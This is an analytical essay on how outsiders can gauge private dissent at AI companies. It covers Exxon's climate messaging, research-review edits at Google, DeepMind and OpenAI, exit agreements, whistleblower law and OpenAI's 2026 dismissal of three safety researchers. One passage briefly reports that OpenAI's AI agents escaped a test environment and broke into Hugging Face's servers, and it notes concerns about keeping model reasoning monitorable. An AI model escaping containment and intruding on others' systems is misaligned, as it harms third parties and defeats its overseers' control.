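The figure for internal documents depends heavily on how Supran and Oreskes treated early doubts. They excused doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about whether humans were responsible in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years. Without this allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents simply acknowledged human-caused climate change, while 11 were mixed and 4 expressed doubt. The allowance is reasonable. A 1982 Exxon paper stated that there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming, but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius, which was a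 fair summary of the science at the time. In private, the company's staff wrote about both the likely warming and the uncertainties rather than expressing certainty, and the advertorials mostly kept the uncertainties.

ExxonMobil objected to the study in a comment that Vijay Swarup, a vice president, published in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) summarizes the comment. The outlet has a stake in the dispute because it first published many of the internal documents and, as it discloses, shares a funder with the researchers. Swarup complained that the study covered only a tiny part of the advertorials, selected by the campaign group Greenpeace, and that it used Mobil's advertisements to show that Exxon had contradicted itself. He also cited a review, commissioned by ExxonMobil, that criticized the study's method.

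Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that no more than 4 percent of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so the relevant sample was bound to be small. They also pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for the review, which Swarup's comment did not disclose. The payment is a reason to read the review carefully, but it doesn't show that the criticisms are wrong.

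The complaint about sampling was partly justified. In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched much more widely and collected 1,448 advertisements, most of them irrelevant. With the larger sample, the share of advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that expressed doubt was 72 percent, compared with 81 percent in the original study of that period. For 1972 to 2009, 51 percent expressed doubt and only 38 percent acknowledged human-caused climate change, nearly all of them implicitly, so the advertorials still contrasted with the scientific papers.

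The objection about Exxon and Mobil matters more for anyone trying to learn what staff believed. Before the merger, the internal documents came largely from Exxon and the advertorials from Mobil, and one company's private papers cannot show that another company hid what its own employees thought. Supran and Oreskes reply partly that the merged company inherited responsibility for both, but that settles only who is to blame. Their better evidence is that a 1983 Mobil report discussed the possibility that burning fossil fuels would raise temperatures and flood coastal cities, and that the merged company kept publishing advertorials that expressed doubt about climate change after 1999.

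Only 4 of the 20 internal documents that took a position date from 1989 to 2004, so the study offers little evidence of what managers were telling one another while those advertorials ran. The scientific papers do overlap with the advertorials, and in the late 1990s and early 2000s, papers and advertorials from the same years contradicted each other. But one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 52 of the 72 papers, so the 83 percent figure, which is a share of documents, doesn't show what share of the company's scientists accepted climate change.

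A few planning documents help explain the difference by showing that Exxon was choosing what to tell a particular audience. In 1980 the company drew up a communications plan aimed at "opinion leaders who are not scientists," and by 1988–89 the plan included an explicit goal to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Much of the material that contradicted the advertorials was already public, but it was in journals that few people outside the field read, while the advertorials reached millions. Readers can likewise compare an AI company's research papers and investor filings with what it tells lawmakers, without waiting for a leak.

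### Why the numbers don't transfer to AI companies

The Fed's ratio of spoken objections to formal dissents is not a sound basis for estimating private disagreement at Anthropic or OpenAI from the number of public critics. The FOMC has twelve members who vote on a specific proposal, and the public learns how each of them voted. AI companies do not normally ask their staff to vote on a policy post, so there is no formal dissent to count. Many employees will never have discussed the post, whereas everyone on the FOMC has to form a view about interest rates.

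The pressures on people also differ, because an AI company can fire an engineer, whereas Greenspan could not fire a governor or a regional president. But some engineers could easily find other work, so it is hard to predict whether the gap between private and public opinion is wider at AI companies than at the Fed.

The Fed also has nearly complete transcripts, whereas private records from AI companies are likely to look more like ExxonMobil's. Journalists found 28 of the 32 internal documents in Supran and Oreskes' study, and the company released 22, many of them the same ones, to show that critics had quoted it selectively. The journalists and the company each had reasons for choosing the documents they did. A collection like that can prove that certain people knew about or objected to something, but it can't show how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

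## Review of research and public comment before release

ExxonMobil's scientists published papers that contradicted the company's advertisements, so outsiders could compare the two. Research papers might reveal similar disagreement within AI companies, since their writers know the technology well and sometimes get results their employer won't like. But the employer usually reads the papers first. Publication review, in which an employer approves, changes or blocks what its staff publish, can remove signs of disagreement before outsiders see them.

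### How a paper gets approved

Google's process is the best documented, because a 2020 dispute made internal emails public. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints two of them, one from Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, and one from Jeff Dean, who ran its research division. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, provides much of the remaining detail.

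Authors had to submit every paper for internal review before sending it to a conference or journal, and Dean wrote that the company required two weeks for this. For some subjects, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they began the work. A "cross functional team," as Dean called it, then read the paper. Current and former employees told Reuters that the standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Reviewers could ask authors to change words, delete product names or drop a finding, and they could also reject the paper.

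In the case that caused the dispute, Dean and another executive made the final decision. Few companies seem to give researchers a right of appeal to anyone outside management. According to *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the de facto policy at many companies is that the employer has the final say and can stop a paper when that suits its interests.

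### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" in 2020. The title compares language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes a draft that Bender supplied. The draft warned that large models use a great deal of energy and money, and that they learn from more text than anyone can check for racist or sexist language. It also argued that they draw research away from systems that might understand language, and that people could use their fluent output to spread misinformation. Google's search engine already used a model of this kind.

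Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and got approval the next day, according to Vice. In her email she wrote that she had told the policy and public relations teams about the project before writing anything, and had asked more than 30 researchers for comments. In November her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by the 27th. When she asked who had objected and why, she learned that her manager could read her a confidential document, but she could not know who wrote it.

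According to Dean, Gebru then demanded the names of everyone consulted, among other conditions, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her.

Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper: it was submitted with only a day for review, and it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. In a public statement quoted by Information Age, he added that highlighting risks without pointing out ways to deal with them "misses the mark."

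The first reason is weak. Vice cites internal data, published by the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change, showing that most reviews happened just before the deadline and 41 percent after it. The group supported Gebru, but if its figures are right, Google was enforcing a rule it routinely let others break. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

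Dean had a better case on the content. The draft cited a 2019 estimate that one method of developing a language model produced about as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), another Reuters report, quotes Dean later telling staff it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better statistics. Gebru defended the citation. The draft also had 128 references and mentioned several attempts to shrink models and measure their biases, though it described them as insufficient. Bender said she was open to adding more references. An error of that kind would justify asking for a correction, and the conference would have its own experts review the paper anyway.

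If Gebru had quietly withdrawn the paper, outsiders would probably have learned nothing about the disagreement. Dean said Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by her or the other Google authors, and anyone reading those could reasonably have thought relations were good. Nearly 2,700 employees eventually signed a letter supporting Gebru. The published paper also doesn't list Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, under her real name. She said the company ordered her name removed, and a version that appeared online in January 2021 listed a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" with no Google affiliation.

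### Edits to other Google papers

Google's reviewers changed three other papers in 2020, though few outsiders would have noticed anything odd about them. Employees said that in June of that year the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics." It covered dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and self-driving vehicles. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

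One of the three papers was about software that recommends videos and articles. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft raised concerns that such software can promote disinformation, unfair results and "insufficient diversity of content." The published paper instead says that it can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content." The authors also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. The final version did not credit Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters couldn't determine.

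A paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after reviewers asked for the change, a source told Reuters.

The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter book. Getting it approved took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits. He wrote that they had required "considerations" in place of "concerns" and "risks" in place of "dangers," and had removed mentions of Google's technology and the finding about copyright. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone, saying they had corrected legal terms the researchers had used inaccurately.

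The Reuters reporting is unusually good evidence of edits made during review, because Reuters could compare drafts with published versions or talk to people who had seen both. It doesn't show how common such edits were. Dean said the division produced more than 1,000 projects in a year, including over 200 papers on responsible AI, and nobody outside Google knows how many of the others changed in review. The published version of Carlini's paper still reports its main finding, that models leak personal data.

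In February 2021 Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing." Google Research began testing a questionnaire to sort papers by risk, and executives promised that most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that the company had since made its research review more consistent and transparent, though a consistent review can still be strict.

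### Google DeepMind's rules of 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the report as saying that researchers now needed several approvals and that the company could hold back certain papers for six months. The embargo applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI.

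DeepMind never released some papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists work that contained sensitive information about the Gemini models and comparisons in which Gemini did worse than its competitors. To avoid looking hostile, DeepMind also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models, including OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The review therefore held back even some results that would have made Google look better by comparison.

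DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. This is compatible with everything the scientists described, since a laboratory can publish a great deal and still hold back its most interesting or embarrassing results. By January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* was describing this kind of secrecy as an industry-wide habit.

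One scientist told the *Financial Times* that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer" for a researcher. Some researchers left over this, so they were no longer at DeepMind to object. According to figures from the data firm Zeki, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the new rules. It also coincided with huge pay offers from rivals, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public, all of which DeepMind staff mentioned to Nolan, so the rules may explain only a little of it.

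### OpenAI and research on jobs

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and then advised its leaders on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024, partly because of the company's publication review. He explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he could not publish on everything he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much." He also wanted to be more independent and felt he had done much of what he came to do.

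Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing bad news. In the same post he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about the leaders, his remark was closer to a shared view than to a departing employee's dissent, though the company had not put it so bluntly in public.

The accusations became sharper in December 2025, when *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had grown more "guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as evidence on the jobs AI might replace. Futurism puts the number of sources at four. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says at least two people had quit over it. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September and later joined METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher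 Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes from his parting message to colleagues, which described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm." Futurism paraphrased this as "propaganda arm," a harsher charge than Cunningham made.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message that *WIRED* also saw. He argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it is a leading company that puts AI into the world and not only a research institution. This is a disagreement about the role of a company's researchers. An economist who finds that AI will eliminate many jobs would normally publish the finding and let others work out what to do. Kwon seems to think the company also has some responsibility to offer an answer, which in practice could mean waiting to publish until it has one.

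*WIRED* also reported that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job includes defending the company politically. Chatterji's team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Lehane could have influenced the research through this reporting line, but that doesn't prove that he did, and the favorable finding may well be correct. Gizmodo's summary names no specific study that OpenAI blocked, so the evidence is weaker than at Google, where Reuters identified the sentences that had changed.

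### Which interventions the case for review covers

Companies have four good reasons to read papers before release. A paper that explains how to break into a model could help criminals. The company's name is on the work, so it has an interest in the work's accuracy. Competitors may copy a valuable technique. And if a researcher with no legal training writes that a product violates European privacy law, the claim may be wrong, and it may turn up in a lawsuit whether or not it is correct.

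| Reported intervention | Best available reason | Does the reason cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google ordered the withdrawal of "Stochastic Parrots" | Accuracy | It covers a request for corrections, but hardly a withdrawal |
| Google asked for a positive tone in the paper on recommendations | None | No |
| Google had authors soften a reference to Translate's mistakes | Accuracy | Only if the draft overstated them |
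| Google removed legal risks from the paper on leaked training data | Legal exposure | Yes |
| Google changed "concerns" to "considerations" in the same paper | Legal exposure | Barely |
| DeepMind delayed strategically sensitive papers | Trade secrets | Yes |
| DeepMind held back unfavorable comparisons with rivals | None | No |
| DeepMind blocked papers on flaws in rivals' models | Security | It covers a delay while the rival fixes the flaw, but not a permanent block |
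| OpenAI became more guarded about research on job losses | None | No, unless one accepts Kwon's argument |

The judgments in the last column are debatable, and legal exposure is the hardest to assess. A plaintiff can quote almost any unflattering sentence about a product, so a cautious lawyer could object to nearly all of them in good faith. Accuracy raises a similar problem because every paper leaves out some relevant work, and a reviewer who wants to stop one can always find a gap.

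A company could fairly argue that it needs no special reason to refuse publication. It pays for the research, its staff knew the rules when they joined, and nobody expects a car maker to publish tests in which its cars came second. But readers then can't assume that the papers that do appear are a fair sample of what the staff found.

### How much a filter can distort

Review before release can make a company's published research more favorable than its research as a whole, even if every published study is accurate. Suppose researchers at a company finish twenty studies of its products in a year, ten favorable and ten unfavorable. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the favorable studies and 40 percent of the unfavorable ones. Outsiders then see nine favorable studies and four unfavorable ones, so 69 percent of the published studies are favorable, compared with 50 percent of the completed ones.

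Reviewers could have applied the four reasons above without trying to hide anything and still produced the same approval rates, because unfavorable studies are more likely to describe security holes or raise legal questions.

A reader who knew the publication rates could correct for them by dividing nine by 0.9 and four by 0.4, which gives ten studies of each kind. Without the rates, the reader can't distinguish this company from one that completed nine favorable studies and four unfavorable ones and published them all.

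Researchers also learn what reviewers will accept. If they expect trouble and carry out only five of the ten unfavorable studies, and reviewers approve two, the favorable share rises to nine out of eleven, or 82 percent. But the company's records would look better, because its reviewers would have blocked three unfavorable studies instead of six. Editing can have as large an effect as blocking. If reviewers approve the original four unfavorable studies but have two rewritten to read as favorable, as roughly happened to Google's paper on recommendations, outsiders see eleven favorable studies out of thirteen, or 85 percent.

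An embargo does less damage. If the company delays every unfavorable study by six months but eventually publishes them all, the mix of new publications is skewed only for the first six months, as long as staff produce favorable and unfavorable studies at a steady rate. But by the time the delayed studies come out, many will describe models that customers no longer use.

Even the corrected count would be a poor measure of staff opinion. A researcher who finds that Gemini scores lower than a rival model on some test may be happy with how Google DeepMind is run, and an engineer who wants the company to stop building AI may publish only research that improves it.

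### What the companies disclose about their rules

No leading AI company appears to publish the figures needed for such a correction. As of early December 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta seems to have published rules on who must approve a research paper, on what grounds they can refuse, and whether the authors can appeal. Google has described a central team that checks proposals for AI research against the company's published principles, with advice from specialists in fields such as security, privacy and human rights. That description covers which projects go ahead, but not who can change the wording of a finished paper.

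OpenAI advertised in 2026 for a communications manager for safety research, who would work with researchers, policy staff and lawyers to shape how the public understands the research. The advertisement doesn't indicate whether the manager could withhold a paper from publication.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects staff who report problems, including safety problems, but the right to report a problem is different from permission to publish research about it. When Anthropic released its whistleblowing policy, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, noted that only OpenAI had already done so. AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published theirs in fragments or not at all.

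Rules for personal posts are just as hard to find. OpenAI has the clearest statement, on politics, which allows employees to donate to candidates and advise campaigns in their personal capacities and adds that they then "speak for themselves and not OpenAI." The company was answering questions about its president, Greg Brockman, who supports Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most AI safety regulation. The statement leaves unclear whether an engineer may post that OpenAI's latest model is unsafe.

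Anthropic also seems to have no public rule on the subject. Karnofsky and Marks have both written about the dangers of AI with disclaimers that they were speaking for themselves, so the company tolerates some public comment, at least from senior people. Outsiders can't tell whether a colleague read the posts beforehand, or whether junior staff would feel equally free. A disclaimer also doesn't release anyone from a non-disparagement agreement or protect them from being fired. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

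## Contracts, whistleblower rules and the dismissal of staff who speak

An employee who disagrees with an AI company's position can say so online without asking anyone, but may lose their job for it. Most private employers in the United States can fire people for any reason that no specific law forbids, and the constitutional right to free speech limits the government, not companies. Someone who leaves also loses any unvested shares, which are shares the company has promised but the employee hasn't yet worked there long enough to earn. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing even the shares they had already earned. A researcher on an H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another employer, change visa status or leave the country.

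### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Under the company's paperwork, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release included a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to criticize the company and had no end date. A confidentiality clause forbade them to mention that the agreement existed.

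The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in *Vox* in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. His signature makes the explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

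Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Former employees still had to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

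Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, the threat could still have kept people quiet. The confidentiality clause also hid the reason for their silence. A reader in 2023 who noticed how few former employees criticized OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that most had left on good terms, with no way of knowing that many had signed a promise not to criticize it.

Anthropic also had such agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some past ones had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them. McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. The company put a similar promise in its safety framework that October. A former employee could rely on these promises when warning that a new model is dangerous, but perhaps not when criticizing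 the company's lobbying as cynical.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to accept four principles. Under the first three, a company would not forbid criticism over risk-related concerns or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits. It would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It would also support "a culture of open criticism" by letting employees raise these concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.

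Under the fourth principle, which went furthest, companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to take their concerns to the public. A company could fairly object that this leaves each employee to judge when a process has failed, and that the company can't undo a disclosure if the employee judges badly.

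All four principles cover only concerns about risk, not disagreement in general. They would do little to help an engineer who believes the company exaggerates the danger from AI, or that it should support a particular bill for commercial reasons.

Thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

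Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. All four current OpenAI employees were anonymous, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. This pattern is what one would expect if people with a job to lose were more cautious, but thirteen people, most of them from one company, are far too few to estimate how many employees were afraid to speak. Hilton and colleagues wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, and that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

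### Which disclosures the law protects

Lawmakers have since filled part of this gap. The table covers two sets of rules in force in early December 2026 and one federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not appear to have become law.

| | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
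| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | A breach of federal law, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees for protected reports or using contracts to prevent them. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. These protections apply only to employees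 responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as product engineers, have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers all employees but mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Suppose a safety researcher at the imaginary 400-person laboratory, which is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply, discovers that managers skipped a test promised in the laboratory's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the researcher could report this to the attorney general, and the laboratory could not lawfully fire them for it. SB 53 would not protect the researcher if they told a newspaper instead. It also would not protect them for complaining, to anyone, that the laboratory had opposed a good bill.

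A position statement can be the subject of a protected report in one situation. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A researcher could therefore report a public claim that a model is safe if they had evidence that executives had privately concluded it was dangerous. But if a researcher estimates the danger at 30 percent and the chief executive honestly estimates it at 2 percent, that disagreement alone is not a violation.

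Federal securities law similarly protects people who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Commission's rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Commission that OpenAI's agreements had obstructed them. Now that Anthropic has filed a prospectus, an employee who thinks it misleads investors about the dangers of AI can report that to the Commission, but an employee who finds it accurate and objects to selling shares at all has no violation to report.

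The European directive comes closest to protecting public speech. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff as well as employees. A person may go public after reporting to an authority that failed to act in time, or immediately if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. However, the report must concern a breach, and an EU rule gives limited help to someone an American company fires in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, though British law protects some reports of danger to health and safety even when nobody has broken the law.

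Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American federal bill in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would bar companies from using contracts to waive those protections. Because it covers failures to respond to danger, a report could qualify even if the company was breaking no existing law. The bill would not cover someone who argued publicly, in general terms, that the company should slow down.

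California law gives some protection to employees who disagree with their employer about policy. Two sections of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to threaten dismissal over them, and the state's supreme court has read "political activity" broadly. An engineer who campaigns for a bill that the employer opposes may therefore have a claim. But the law doesn't permit the engineer to reveal confidential information while campaigning, and the engineer would have to prove that the campaigning was the reason for the dismissal. The prospect of winning a lawsuit years later may also do little to reassure an employee who is deciding whether to post a criticism.

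### What the companies' own policies add

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies for raising concerns can protect more than the law requires. OpenAI's policy lets staff report safety problems anonymously. Anthropic's safety framework has for years included a way to report suspected violations of the framework itself. These channels are useful to an employee who has found a problem and wants it corrected.

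Whistleblower policies are much less useful to outsiders trying to learn what staff think. Complaints handled as intended stay inside the company or go to a regulator who may keep them confidential, so a company with an excellent reporting system could have many serious complaints and no visible ones. Neither company's policy promises that employees can attack its public positions under their own names and keep their jobs. However it is worded, a promise not to retaliate is also hard for outsiders to check, because an employer that fires someone who raised concerns will usually give another reason, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe it.

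### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

This happened at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In July, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examine internal records of the incident. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

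Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to arrange an agreement among AI companies to keep their models "monitorable." Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehavior, but some new designs make that harder. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang had also coined "pacing," the term used in the July employee letter.

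Monitorability was already contentious. On September 1 *The Information* published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. The technology site TNW (2026) reported that in a public exchange that followed, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and wrote that he wanted to prevent a race toward models nobody could monitor. On September 12 Altman promised outside evaluators more access to the company.

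OpenAI fired all three researchers around the end of that month, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on October 1. The company initially said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

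Korbak, Wang and Balesni stayed silent in public for a week. On October 8 they released *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each posted a personal account.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the reason was "the way I communicated with METR," and replied that talking to METR was his job. He received no specifics and nothing in writing. In the letter, the three added that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it.

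In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says someone told him on the exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied ever having shared any. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

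Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang later asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with Wang's own. After opening a sensitive one by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

Korbak and colleagues also denied giving *The Information* its story, which they thought had damaged their work. They had heard rumors about a shared "board-level memo" but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to outside auditors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

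NPR obtained from OpenAI an internal memo by an unnamed research leader. OpenAI said it had circulated the memo to staff on October 7, the day before the letter appeared online. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI issued its public statement on October 9. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a significant breach of trust "beyond what they had disclosed," while praising the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas." The company also announced that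 it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

### What remains disputed

OpenAI and the researchers agree on more than the headlines suggested. OpenAI endorsed the researchers' recommendations, and the researchers acknowledge some of the conduct that could have led to their dismissal: Korbak communicated closely with METR, Balesni shared documents outside the company, and Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the rules and whether there was other relevant conduct.

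OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the three researchers describe procedures that were changing as they worked. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the policies that applied in August and September. Outsiders would still need to see what the researchers sent, which OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons to withhold.

METR's role in the decision is also uncertain. Korbak and Balesni both connect their dismissals to contact with outside organizations. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator. That wording leaves open the possibility that some of the alleged violations involved METR. METR declined to comment.

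Even complete records might not establish OpenAI's motive. It could have fired people who acted in good faith because it believed they had been careless with secrets, or it could have used real violations as a pretext for removing troublesome employees. The best test would be to check whether OpenAI kept other employees who had handled information in the same way. Google's critics tried to make this kind of comparison for Google's two-week review rule, but nobody has published one for OpenAI.

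An earlier case with some of the same features is that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account is Aschenbrenner's own. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking because he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his departure. Two similar disputes two years apart are a reason to take a possible pattern seriously, but they would also be unsurprising at a company with valuable secrets and safety staff with many friends at other organizations.

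SB 53 probably covers the jobs all three researchers held, and it protects some concerns that employees raise with their superiors. But it does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, because METR is neither a superior nor a public authority. The "Right to Warn" signers had asked for protection for staff who took concerns to an independent organization with relevant expertise, a description that fits METR well.

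### How a dismissal changes the meaning of silence

Other employees draw lessons from a dismissal based on what they believe about it, even if they are wrong. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now get people fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." The three dismissed employees have an interest in claiming that their firing did wider harm, and they no longer worked there when they wrote this. Still, their claim is a reasonable prediction about people who know that three colleagues lost their jobs but don't know exactly why.

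Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 5 or 40 people at the imaginary laboratory strongly object to a new position. Each objector has a 5 percent chance of speaking publicly within a month, independently of the others. If there are 5 objectors, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If there are 40, it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. After a month of silence, the reader should think the chance that there are only 5 objectors is

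0.77 / (0.77 + 0.13) ≈ 86 percent.

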